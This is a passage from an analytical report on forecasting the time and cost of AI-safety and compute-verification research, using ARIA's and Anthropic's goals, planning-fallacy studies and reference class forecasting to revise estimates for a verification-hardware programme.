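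The £18 million went to mathematical tools that let AI systems write software together with a proof that it is correct. ARIA later dropped its second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, the new director, wrote in her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA made the change partly because international agreement to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time.

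By May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money for the tools, but not all of it for applications. Some earlier projects on physical systems are continuing. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the process. Ammann now defines success, in the narrow sense, as "credible proof points" by the end of the programme, along with the tools that made them possible. She also plans to keep revising what counts as ambitious as AI improves. This is sensible in a fast-moving field, but it makes the new goal harder to judge than the old one.

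The end date and the budget have not changed. If the programme closes on schedule, its overrun ratio will be 1.0 for both time and cost, even though ARIA has abandoned much of the original plan. The ratio is therefore of little use for judging a programme with a fixed budget and end date, because problems show up as changes to the goal. ARIA's change of plan may have kept it from spending £18 million to duplicate work that AI companies were already doing. It also means the gatekeeper idea will get a much smaller test in physical systems than ARIA first intended.

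### Anthropic's dated goals

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February 2026, includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Anthropic's *Previous goals* keeps the original wording of each goal the company has completed, changed or dropped, so readers can compare the outcome with what Anthropic first promised. Seven goals had an outcome by 19 October 2026.

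| Goal | First published date | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | High | Finished on 29 March |
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Recorded as complete on 2 April |
| Inventory and early cost analysis for a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Not given | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
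| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Not given | Published in June |
| Prototype that links a model's outputs to its exact weights | 30 September 2026 | Not given | Finished on time |
| Oversight of training data, and assessments of model behaviour | 1 October 2026 | Moderate; high for assessments without interpretability | Partly done, then retired |
| Automated attacks on safeguards that match human testers | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

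The work on automated attacks is the clearest case of safety research finishing ahead of its target date. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons, and pays outsiders who find ways around them. The goal was an internal system at least as good at this as all those outsiders combined. Anthropic warned in February that this was a research problem and that progress might be hard to predict.

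Anthropic compared its system with human testers in 24 comparisons, covering eight questions on each of three generations of filters. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 and tied in one. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human competitions ran for weeks or months. Anthropic had allowed 316 days for the goal and took 229, an overrun ratio of about 0.7. The company graded its own work and has not yet published the details, but it had chosen the comparison with human testers in advance.

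The secure research environment has the highest overrun ratio on the list, about 4.2. On 2 April, Anthropic gave itself 43 days to produce the inventory and cost analysis, but it took 181. The company said it had moved people to a broader security effort that it considered more valuable, so the delay is not evidence that the work was harder than expected, although anyone relying on the May date still had to wait until September.

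The prototype for linking outputs to weights, the numbers that define a trained model, is a kind of AI verification tool, because it can help confirm which model is answering customers. Anthropic had the system running on live traffic about six months after setting the goal, which is fast compared with the hardware forecasts. But Anthropic was checking its own computers. A foreign government would also need a reason to trust the checking system, and Anthropic's goal did not require it to provide one.

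Anthropic retired the goal on training data and behaviour 18 days after its deadline. It had kept its published principles for Claude up to date and used interpretability in its assessments, but had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That decision is reasonable, but Anthropic had promised a systematic process as part of the goal and no longer runs one.

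Anthropic may change the roadmap at any time, although it says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't deliver. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the entries are "public goals" and not commitments. Some are hard for outsiders to check. For example, Anthropic wants to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, but it withholds parts of the roadmap for security reasons. It also aims to automate the investigation of cyber attacks and keep central records of all critical AI development inside the company by 1 January 2027.

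### How far to trust a small sample

Anthropic met five of the seven goals by the first published date or within a day of it. If these were independent samples from a larger class of goals, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 29% to 96%. Even that range is too narrow, because the goals are not independent, since one company set them, did the work and judged the results.

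The sample also favours easy work. Only small goals set in February 2026 could produce a result by October, and two of the seven were a report and a set of policy proposals. The goals that would need scientific breakthroughs have deadlines in 2027, so a success rate calculated now would be a poor guide to them. Organisations also choose which goals to publish, and may leave out the ones they doubt they can meet.

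Even these few cases disprove the claim that safety research always runs late. They also show that factors other than technical difficulty often decide the outcome. OpenAI dissolved its team, ARIA changed its aim, and Anthropic moved staff to other work. None of the three finished its original work late because the work proved harder than expected, which is what people usually mean by an overrun. The sample does not justify a standard correction to research dates, and averaging the two ratios, 0.7 and 4.2, would not produce a valid one.

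### Why research is harder to date than a device

Engineers can split a device into parts and estimate each one, as Petrie and Aarne did for a flexHEG. The estimates may be wrong, but other engineers can check the list of parts. OpenAI had no such list for superalignment. When it announced the four-year goal, it said it expected its priorities to "evolve substantially" and would probably add entirely new areas of research. Leike said in an interview soon afterwards that he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than people.

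Interpretability research shows how planning from a list of remaining steps can go wrong. Amodei recounts that researchers were stuck for a while because single neurons in a language model mix many unrelated concepts. They made progress by separating the concepts with sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing. Anthropic used the technique to find more than 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. A planner could have concluded from those figures that the work was about 3% complete and forecast how long the other 97% would take.

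But finding more concepts may not lead to better audits. Sheshadri and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders gave their investigator little benefit on any type of model. They also found that a tool could fail to help even when it produced useful evidence, because the investigator used it too little or drew the wrong conclusion. Anthropic's newer method instead describes internal states directly in words. The planner would have measured progress on an approach that researchers had partly moved away from.

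Without an agreed test, people could also declare a tool a success or a failure by choosing which models to judge it on. Sheshadri and colleagues' best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training against confession.

Anthropic and its critics could more easily agree on whether Amodei's goal had been met if Anthropic fixed the test in advance. For example, an outside group could plant one problem in each of 50 models. Auditors would then have until 31 December 2027 to identify at least 80% of the problems, using interpretability tools but not the training data, with one guess per model. This test would cover only planted problems, which may be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident.

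## Why first estimates of time and cost run low

First estimates are much more often too short than too long, though Anthropic finished its system for automated attacks in less time than it had allowed. Short estimates have several causes, which need different remedies. For example, a penalty for lateness may deter a bidder from promising a date it knows is false, but it does little for a team that believes it can meet the date.

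### The planning fallacy

In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky described the planning fallacy, in which people confidently expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. They thought this happens because planners take the inside view and neglect the record of similar tasks, from which they could have learned something about delays that nobody can name in advance.

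Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students in Canada to predict when they would hand in their honours theses, which they were then finishing. Each student gave a best guess, a date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when the theses arrived.

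| Forecast | Average prediction | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, 64% longer than their best guess. Even that average is too low, because it leaves out four students who still had not finished two semesters later.

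Nearly every student should have finished by their worst-case date, but only about half did, so that date was in practice close to a P50. The upper end of a range in a technology roadmap, such as "two to five years", may also be closer to a median than to a worst case.

The students' forecasts were still informative, because those who predicted longer times tended to take longer. The correlation between their best guesses and actual times was 0.77. Similarly, a forecaster could be right that one verification tool will take longer than another, even if both predicted dates are too early.

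In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. About 71% of their remarks were about plans for the work, 3% about problems that might come up, and 7% about their own past projects. On average they were 84% certain of finishing on time, and 44% did. When the students explained why an earlier project had run late, they tended to blame temporary outside events specific to that project. A hardware team could dismiss a late chip delivery in the same way and not allow for another in its next plan.

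The optimism does not seem to come from wanting to look good. In a further experiment, students who were told that the researchers would compare their predictions with the results were just as optimistic as the rest. The average bias almost disappeared when students had to recall how long earlier assignments took and connect those experiences with the new assignment, but not when they only had to recall them. Their predictions were then about as likely to be too long as too short, but the typical error was no smaller.

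People who forecast someone else's work tend to overestimate how long it will take. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 observers information about students who were about to do a computer assignment, including each student's own prediction. On average, the students expected to finish in 5.5 days, the observers expected them to take 8.5, and they actually took 6.8. Neither group was significantly more accurate. A funder who replaces a developer's date with a sceptic's may therefore get a date that is too late instead of one that is too early.

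Students working alone for a few weeks are very different from a team designing secure hardware for several years, but the bias also affects professionals. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which engineers consistently underestimated how long it would take to overhaul power station equipment. Freakonomics reports similar findings for stockbrokers, electrical engineers and doctors. The size of the error, however, does not carry over. Adding 64% to IFP's three years would give 4.9 years, but the 64% comes from psychology theses.

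*Moving Beyond the Planning Fallacy* (Ika, Pinto and Love, 2022) describes the fallacy as a tendency to make forecasts that are unrealistically close to the best case. IFP's forecast is exposed to this error. Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, who wrote the IFP essay, have both directed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and know the hardware's design well, so it is natural for them to forecast from the plan. They believe that three years and $30 million could be enough if the programme is "done correctly", a condition close to the students' best case. They praise DARPA's record in general but don't compare their figures with the time or cost of any finished project.

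### Low figures that win approval

Some planners give a figure they know is too low because a realistic one would lose them the project, a practice known as strategic misrepresentation. Once work has begun, the sponsor must either pay more or abandon what it has already bought, so a bidder who expects extra money later has little reason to be honest at the start. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, treat honest error and deliberate deception as two explanations for why such projects go wrong.

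Deception is much harder to show than optimism, because a dishonest estimate and an honest mistake can produce the same overrun. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui think Flyvbjerg and others have relied too heavily on both explanations. In TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, they contrast this approach with that of researchers who attribute overruns to changes in a project's scope between the first idea and completion.

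Anyone seeking money for verification hardware has a reason to promise it soon. IFP argues that data centres built over the next few years, which it expects to contain most future AI hardware, will need the technology. An estimate of eight years would badly weaken that argument. This incentive is a reason to check the three-year figure, but it isn't evidence that Ammann and Dalrymple deliberately understated it. A chip maker that doesn't want to add the hardware may have the opposite incentive and could exaggerate its cost.

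A funder can partly separate the two kinds of error by offering to pay only when a team reaches an agreed milestone. A team that believes its date should be willing to accept if it can afford to wait for the money, while one that planned to ask for more later would probably refuse or raise its price. The offer would not make the honest team's forecast more accurate.

### Choosing the most attractive mistake

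The chosen estimate can be too low even when every bidder is honest and unbiased. Suppose five equally capable teams estimate how long it will take to build a tamper-proof enclosure, and the true answer is five years. Their errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of one year. If the funder chooses the shortest estimate, it will be about 3.8 years on average, and the project will take about 1.3 times as long as promised.

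More competition makes the problem worse. With ten teams, the winning estimate averages about 3.5 years, and the overrun ratio rises to more than 1.4. This happens even though every team is honest and the average of all the bids is right, because the funder picks the team that underestimated the most.

A funder could allow for this by choosing the best team but budgeting for the middle estimate. If five teams estimate 3, 4, 5, 5 and 7 years, a plan based on five years is safer than one based on three. The adjustment should be smaller if the quickest team has a better design or more experience, because its shorter estimate is then partly justified.

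The same filter can operate before anyone submits a bid. Researchers are more likely to write up a design that looks quick and cheap, and editors are more likely to publish it. IFP's essay appeared in a collection of "concrete, ambitious ideas", where a twelve-year project of uncertain cost would have been a poor fit. Readers who see only the published proposals can't tell how many slower ones researchers put aside.

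### A tool that a state wants to defeat

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's point about scope matters a great deal for verification, because a finished tool has to keep working while a government tries to defeat it, and a first prototype doesn't. Baker and colleagues warn that a chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user may all be colluding against the verifier. Designers of ordinary security products can usually trust at least one of these parties. Partly because this situation is so unusual, most of the technical problems that Baker and colleagues list were receiving little or no work in early 2025.

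The requirements for a network tap can grow because encryption that keeps spies out of a data centre can also make the data that the tap copies unreadable. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a workshop report, describes how the encryption needed for Security Level 5, a standard meant to withstand the most capable states, might cause problems of this kind. The participants discussed workarounds, which would also take time to build and test.

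Each government may also distrust processors supplied by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing taps on every wire that carries data into or out of a group of chips. The taps fingerprint all the traffic so that a secure facility can check the original data later, as in Harack's recomputation scheme.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published on MIRI's website, describes a design that also includes physical monitoring, cutting equipment off from outside networks, wiping memory, accounting for computing resources and repeating the checks on several different kinds of trusted computer. A planner who budgeted only for a network tap would have left out most of these parts.

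Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a testbed of sixteen chips in two servers. The company writes that it "is not a treaty-grade verification stack".

Baker and colleagues suggest developing and piloting the tools first, then bringing in world-class attackers such as intelligence agencies, and only then manufacturing the tools. This order makes good use of the attackers' limited time, but the most serious flaws may surface late. Suppose each round of attack and repair takes nine months and a design has a 50% chance of surviving each round. A schedule with one round allows nine months, but the average is two rounds, or 18 months, and there is a one-in-eight chance that three rounds will not be enough.

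IFP wants the hardware to resist "sophisticated side-channel attacks", which extract secrets from clues such as a chip's power use, but it doesn't specify which attackers the prototype must withstand by the end of the programme's three years. The prototype could resist a university laboratory by then and still need years of work to resist a state. Scher and Thiergart assume well-resourced state adversaries, so their estimate of under two years for a tested flexHEG allows less time for a harder job.

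### The arithmetic of linked tasks

If each of the four components of IFP's hardware has an independent 80% chance of being on time, the chance that all four are on time is about 41%. Joining them into one working system is a fifth job, and if it also has an independent 80% chance, the overall chance falls to about 33% (0.8⁵). Every manager could then truthfully report that their own part will probably be on time, even though the programme as a whole will probably be late. For an 80% chance overall, each of the five jobs would need about a 96% chance (0.8^(1/5) ≈ 0.956).

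The chance that all five parts are on time is higher when delays share a cause. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a supplier delivers the test chips late, which would delay all five parts. For each part to keep an 80% chance of being on time overall, its chance when the chips arrive on time must be 0.8 ÷ 0.85, or about 94%. The chance that everything is on time is then 0.85 × 0.94⁵, or about 63%, nearly twice the 33% chance if the delays were independent.

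Planners make a separate error when they add up the most likely duration of each task. A task can seldom finish much earlier than planned, but it can finish much later, so its average duration is longer than its most likely one. The thesis forecasts in Buehler and colleagues' data had this skewed pattern. Many best guesses were off by no more than five or ten days, some were far too optimistic, and almost none were too pessimistic.

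Suppose a programme has five tasks that engineers must do one after another. Each has a 60% chance of taking 6 months, a 30% chance of 9 months and a 10% chance of 18 months. A planner who adds up the most likely duration of each task, 6 months, gets 30 months and may think a three-year schedule has half a year to spare.

The average duration of one task is 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.1 × 18, or 8.1 months. Five tasks take 40.5 months on average, which is 4.5 months longer than the three years. The spread around that average depends on whether the delays are independent or share a cause.

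| Result for the whole programme | Independent delays | Fully shared delays |
|---|---|---|
| Average duration | 40.5 months | 40.5 months |
| Chance of finishing within 30 months | 8% | 60% |
| Chance of finishing within 36 months | 47% | 60% |
| Chance of taking more than 60 months | 1% | 10% |

When delays on different tasks share a cause, the programme is more likely to meet its deadline but also more likely to overrun badly. All five tasks can then take 18 months each, for a total of seven and a half years. This is much less likely when delays are independent, because a long delay on one task usually comes with ordinary results on the others. A forecaster who treats the tasks as independent will therefore greatly underestimate how likely the worst outcomes are.

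Running the five tasks in parallel would save a lot of time, but the work would not be done until the slowest task finished. With independent delays and the same odds, the chance that all five finish within 6 months is 8%. On average, the last one finishes after about 12.5 months, more than twice the duration every team would call most likely.

Late programmes also cost more because the staff stay on the payroll. At the $250,000 per person-year assumed earlier, a team of 40 costs $10 million a year. If the delays are independent, the five consecutive tasks have a P80 of 48 months. Keeping the full team for that long would cost $40 million, a third more than the original $30 million, even if salaries and equipment cost no more than expected.

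### Can a low estimate be useful?

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that planners underestimate both the problems ahead and their own ability to solve them. He thought this could do good, because a "hiding hand" conceals the problems just long enough for people to start worthwhile projects they would otherwise have rejected. One of his examples was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) recounts that 85% of the bamboo forests meant to supply the mill died. Its managers found other sources of pulp, and thousands of people kept jobs that might never have existed if the planners had foreseen the trouble.

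Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, replied that planners who underestimate a project's difficulties often also overestimate their ability to solve them. The errors reinforce each other, so the project costs more and delivers less than promised. Flyvbjerg reasoned that if Hirschman were right, projects would typically exceed their expected benefits by more than they exceeded their expected costs. He tested this on 2,062 infrastructure projects built between 1927 and 2013 and concluded that the harmful pattern was typical. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, his answer to critics, he accepted that Hirschman's pattern occurs, but in only about a fifth of projects.

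Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, called this test a straw man because Flyvbjerg had compared a narrow set of costs and benefits, leaving out benefits over a project's full life, unintended effects and the problem-solving that interested Hirschman. Ika instead looked for projects that were badly managed but still turned out to be worthwhile. Of 161 projects funded by the World Bank, about 21 (13%) were of this kind, while about 5 (3%) were badly managed and not worthwhile. Lepenies (2018) also criticized Flyvbjerg's method, arguing that large-sample statistics are a poor way to judge qualitative work like Hirschman's.

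Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins applied a modified version of Ika's test to 43 World Bank dams. Fourteen ran well over budget but still produced more value than they cost, with gains totaling $11.3 billion. Nine ran over budget and lost the economy a total of $2.3 billion. They caution that the World Bank appraises its projects unusually well, so failures may be more common elsewhere.

These replies show that a project can overrun its budget and still be a good investment, but not that the low estimate was useful. For that, a researcher would have to show that planners would have rejected a dam if they had known its real cost. Planners might have approved many of the fourteen dams anyway, because the benefits exceeded even the higher cost.

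Low estimates are also harder to justify for a verification tool than for a dam. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins count 40 years of benefits from each dam, so one that opens three years late can still be worth building. A verification tool that arrives three years late may miss the negotiations it was meant to support. If no treaty depends on the tool yet, a sponsor might lose $30 million and still get something useful, such as the better protection against AI model theft that IFP expects from the same hardware. If governments have already signed a treaty that depends on the tool, they could spend those three years bound by rules that neither side can check.

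## Correcting an estimate with the record of past projects

Reference class forecasting corrects an estimate with the outside view. Kahneman and Tversky developed the theory, and Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned it into a working method for the British Department for Transport in 2004.

For IFP's verification hardware, the method raises the estimate from three years and $30 million to a P50 of about four years and $44 million, and a P80 of about six years and $84 million. The choice of reference class has little effect on the timeline but a large effect on the cost.

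### How the method works

The forecaster starts by choosing a class of finished projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe this choice as part art and part science, and say the hardest part is finding good projects with valid data. A narrow class may contain too few projects to show a pattern, while a broad class may include projects that have little in common with the new one.

For each project in the class, the forecaster divides the actual cost or time by the estimate to get an overrun ratio. All the estimates must come from the same decision point. Suppose a device is estimated at $10 million in the first proposal and $16 million when the funder approves it, and it ends up costing $20 million. Its overrun ratio is 2.0 from the proposal but 1.25 from the approval. The forecaster can't use a class that mixes these ratios to correct either kind of estimate.

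The forecaster then sorts the ratios from lowest to highest. The middle ratio gives the P50, and the ratio that 80% of the projects did not exceed gives the P80. The uplift is the percentage to add to the estimate to reach the chosen level. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) reports uplifts from British road data of 15% for a P50, 32% for a P80 and 45% for a P90. A road estimated at £100 million therefore has a P50 of £115 million and a P80 of £132 million, before inflation.

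Rail projects need larger uplifts of 40% for a P50 estimate and 68% for a P90. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives the example of a £4 billion railway, for which investors should add £1.6 billion if they accept a 50% risk of overrun and £2.7 billion if they accept only a 10% risk. The correction moves the planner's best guess toward the class average and widens the range around it.

A forecaster may have good reason to think that a project will do better than its class. Flyvbjerg and colleagues tie the size of this adjustment to how predictable such projects are. One way to write it is:

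forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

The weight given to a team's own estimate, r, runs from 0, if past estimates were no guide to the outcome, to 1, if they were an excellent guide. Suppose similar programmes took five years on average and a team estimates three. The forecast is 3.4 years if r is 0.8 and 4.6 years if r is 0.2. Nobody can measure r for verification hardware yet, because too few projects have finished.

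### The British government's uplifts

The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its rulebook for judging spending proposals, requires officials to correct for optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate costs and schedules and overestimate benefits. Officials should first use their own organisation's past forecast errors and those of similar projects. If they have no such record, they can use generic percentages from HM Treasury, the finance ministry.

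The rulebook is new, but the percentages used to correct for optimism bias still come from a 2002 study by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* (2013), part of the Green Book supplementary guidance, remains their official source and gives a range for each type of project.

| Project type | Added time | Added capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 1–4% | 2–24% |
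| Non-standard buildings | 2–39% | 4–51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 1–20% | 3–44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 3–25% | 6–66% |
| Equipment and development | 10–54% | 10–200% |

The top of each range is the average overrun that Mott MacDonald found, measured from the outline business case, which officials write before final approval. The bottom is a target for well-managed projects by the time the contract is signed. Neither figure is a P50 or a P80, and HM Treasury warns that a project can fall outside the range.

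Officials start with the highest uplift and may lower it only if they have clear evidence, which someone independent should verify, that they have dealt with known causes of overrun. In HM Treasury's example, the full 51% uplift would raise the budget of a £100 million specialist hospital to £151 million. But the managers reuse a proven design, consider only contractors who have delivered this type of project before, and take other steps that together remove about 24% of the bias. This lowers the uplift to 39% and the budget to £139 million, plus just under £1 million for the precautions.

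Verification hardware belongs in the equipment and development row, which covers software, manufactured equipment and "leading edge projects". IFP has no grounds yet for using a figure below the top of that row's range. A named team, signed agreements for donated servers and a written list of the attacks the prototype must survive would all be the kind of evidence HM Treasury asks for. If they removed a quarter of the bias, the cost uplift would fall from 200% to 150%, and the budget from $90 million to $75 million.

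### Why the average is a poor guide

Flyvbjerg's database now holds about 16,000 projects. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 91.5% of them finished over budget, late or both, and the average cost overrun was 62%. Overruns vary widely by project type. The Lowy Institute's *Why big projects fail* reports that they are mildest for solar, wind and road projects and worst for nuclear power, the Olympic Games, IT, hydropower and defence.

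IT has the best published data. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) gathered data on 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014, about half of them from US federal agencies. For 4,677 of these projects, they could compare the actual cost with the estimate in the final business case, the plan an organisation uses to decide whether to go ahead.

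The median project cost about what its managers had estimated (a ratio of 1.0), but the mean ratio was 1.8. According to the journal's *Author's clarification* (2023), 1,870 projects (40%) went over budget, and 495 (11%) cost more than twice the estimate. Interpolating between those figures suggests that about 87% of the projects cost less than 1.8 times their estimate. A manager who budgeted for the average would have set aside too much for most projects and far too little for some.

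A few extreme cases produce this gap between the median and the mean. The worst ratio, about 280, came from a small software job that cost $425,000 on a budget of $1,500. That project adds about 0.06 to the sample mean.

Among projects that cost at least twice their estimate, the overruns approximately follow a power law, a curve on which very large values are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. The share of these projects that exceed x times their estimate is (x/2)^−1.3, so about 41% exceed four times and 12% exceed ten times. Their average ratio of actual to estimated cost on this curve is 2 × 1.3/0.3, or about 8.7. They are 11% of all projects but contribute about half of the overall mean ratio (0.106 × 8.7 ≈ 0.9, out of 1.8).

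Averages from such data are also unstable. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2013), in *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think*, found an average cost overrun of 27% in 1,471 IT projects. The later sample, three times as large, had an average overrun of 80%. The two samples may differ in other ways, but a larger sample is likely to include more of the rare disasters. Even in the smaller sample, a sixth of the projects went over budget by 200% on average and over schedule by almost 70%.

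If the power law's exponent falls from 1.3 to 1 or below, the distribution has no finite mean, and the average never stabilizes however many projects researchers add. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) compares 23 types of project and finds that only IT has a tail this long. Percival, in *When IT Projects Go Wild*, reports an exponent of 0.92 in a sample of 11,011 projects, 5,360 of them from IT. About 18% of the IT projects went more than 50% over budget, and those projects overran by 453% on average.

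The estimated exponents of 1.3 and 0.92 therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether IT overruns have a meaningful average. The answer may depend on where the tail begins, because the 2022 study also found exponents below 1 when it started the tail at 7 to 19 times the estimate. A forecaster can avoid the problem by using percentiles, since a P80 doesn't depend on how bad the worst few projects were. But a P80 also doesn't show how bad the worst outcomes could be, and the *Green Book* gives the same warning about P90s.

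Linked parts may explain the long tail. Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated an IT system with 300 parts, made one part run over budget, and let the overrun spread to any parts that depended on it. Over 5,000 runs, the total costs had a long tail like the real one. This shows that linked parts can produce extreme overruns, but it is weak evidence that they caused the real ones, because the starting overrun could be as large as 280 times a part's normal cost. IFP's design has such links. For example, a change to the interlock could force engineers to redesign the processor and the enclosure around it.

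### Whether corrected forecasts are more accurate

The evidence that the method improves forecasts is thin given how widely planners use it. The American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005 for one-off projects such as stadiums and museums. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) states that the method has proven more accurate than conventional forecasting, but describes its first practical use in planning as still in development. The claim therefore can't have been based on finished infrastructure projects that had used the method.

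The first forecast was much too low. In 2004, the engineering firm Arup reviewed the budget for a tram line in Edinburgh, which the promoters had set at £320 million with a 25% contingency. Arup used the new uplifts to calculate a P50 of £357 million and a P80 of £400 million. The trams opened in 2014, three years late, and cost about £628 million in 2004 prices.

The final cost was closer to Arup's P80 than to the promoters' figure, but it was still 57% above the P80. A P80 should be too low one time in five, so a single miss doesn't discredit it. Arup had also warned that its figures were probably too low, because the uplifts were meant for projects at the decision to build, a stage the tram had not yet reached. IFP's proposal is at a much earlier stage than the tram was.

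Buehler and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with students. It suggests that using the record of past work can remove the average bias from a set of forecasts without making any one forecast much more accurate.

Later researchers have tried the method on other projects. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) cites Awojobi and Jenkins, who applied it to hydroelectric dams, and Batselier and Vanhoucke, who combined it with two other forecasting techniques, which makes it harder to tell how much the reference class contributed. A stronger test would check whether, across several hundred corrected forecasts, about half the projects exceeded their P50 estimates and about a fifth exceeded their P80 estimates.

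### The dispute over baselines

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argue that overruns come from changes in scope. If so, a large overrun ratio may compare the estimate for one project with the final cost of a different one. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* also states that a project with a large overrun is almost never exactly the one that planners first costed. Some managers argue that comparing the final cost with the first budget is unfair if the changes produced a better building or machine.

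In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied to Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui that researchers should measure every project from a consistent baseline. They also argued that the root cause of overruns is bias, and that planners should have expected changes in scope.

The right baseline depends on who is asking. A contractor's skill is easiest to judge by measuring from the contract date, when the design is mostly fixed. A funder deciding whether to start needs the ratio measured from the first approval, including any changes that proved necessary. For verification hardware, most changes would probably be necessary, such as a stronger enclosure after attackers break the first one. The funder should leave out optional extras added later, such as support for a second brand of chip.

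The sample may also be unrepresentative. Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked 367 firms for their IT records, and only 29 agreed. Cancelled projects are missing too, because organisations seldom record those projects' final performance. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that both gaps make IT projects look better than they are, since firms that track their results closely probably manage projects better. That is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without the missing records.

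An overrun ratio leaves out what the project was worth, so Ika's objection to Flyvbjerg's test of the hiding hand applies here too. Reference class forecasting helps a funder decide how much money to set aside, but the funder needs other evidence to decide whether to spend it.

### Three classes applied to the $30 million programme

IT projects are the most favourable class. Their median cost ratio of 1.0 leaves the P50 at $30 million, and interpolation puts the P80 at about 1.4 times the estimate, or $42 million. For time, a sample of 1,355 public-sector IT projects is a good match in length, as they averaged 35 months. They took 24% longer than planned on average, which would turn three years into 3.7. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also fitted a curve to the schedules of 962 IT projects, and its shape implies a P80 of about 5.5 years. These durations are probably a little high because they treat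 an average delay as a median.

NASA's projects are closer to engineering a flexHEG, since spacecraft combine new hardware and software and are very hard to repair after launch. In one set of past NASA projects, the median cost growth was 35% and the mean was 56%. Seventeen projects stayed within budget, and 18 cost at least twice their budgets. A lognormal curve, which is a bell curve with a long upper tail, fits such data reasonably well and gives a P80 of about 2.1 times the estimate. The programme would then have a P50 of $41 million and a P80 of $64 million.

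The NASA figures only cover cost. If a programme spends money at a constant rate, a 35% cost overrun means a 35% delay, which gives a P50 of 4.1 years and a P80 of 6.4. This assumption suits a programme that spends most of its money on salaries, but it overstates the delay if the extra money goes on equipment.

HM Treasury's equipment and development row is the nearest substitute for a class of publicly funded research programmes. Its upper figures give averages of 4.6 years and $90 million. The table below converts these averages into percentiles by assuming, for convenience, the same proportional spread as the NASA projects.

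| Reference class | Time, P50 | Time, P80 | Cost, P50 | Cost, P80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT projects | 3.7 years | 5.5 years | $30 million | $42 million |
| NASA projects | 4.1 years | 6.4 years | $41 million | $64 million |
| Equipment and development | 4.0 years | 6.3 years | $78 million | $122 million |
| Equal weight on all three | 3.9 years | 6.1 years | $44 million | $84 million |

The last row pools the three distributions as if each class were equally likely to be the right one. If the programme were funded in January 2027, the P50 date for the prototype would fall near the end of 2030 and the P80 date in early 2033. The programme would have about a 30% chance of staying within $30 million. These figures exclude the work that follows the prototype.

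The P80 for cost is plausible given the staffing. A team of 40 costs about $10 million a year at the salaries assumed earlier, so six years of work would cost $60 million. The other $24 million could pay for a small prototyping cluster, specialists to attack the device and several rounds of test chips.

The choice of reference class affects the cost estimate much more than the time estimate. The P50 for cost runs from $30 million to $78 million, while the P50 for time varies by less than half a year. Part of the agreement on time is artificial, because two of the classes use the same assumed spread. A less favourable set of software projects would also widen the range of time estimates. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a study in which 106 projects at one company took, on average, twice as long as estimated. That overrun would turn an estimate of three years into six.

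Every figure in the table also assumes that the programme finishes. If it had a 20% chance of cancellation, the overall P50 for time would rise from 3.9 years to about 4.6, and no date would be a safe P80, because the chance of ever getting a prototype would be only 80%.

The programme could also run for exactly three years, spend exactly $30 million, and end with hardware only at TRL 4, one or two levels below the target. As with ARIA's programme, the accounts would show no overrun.

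### The reference class problem

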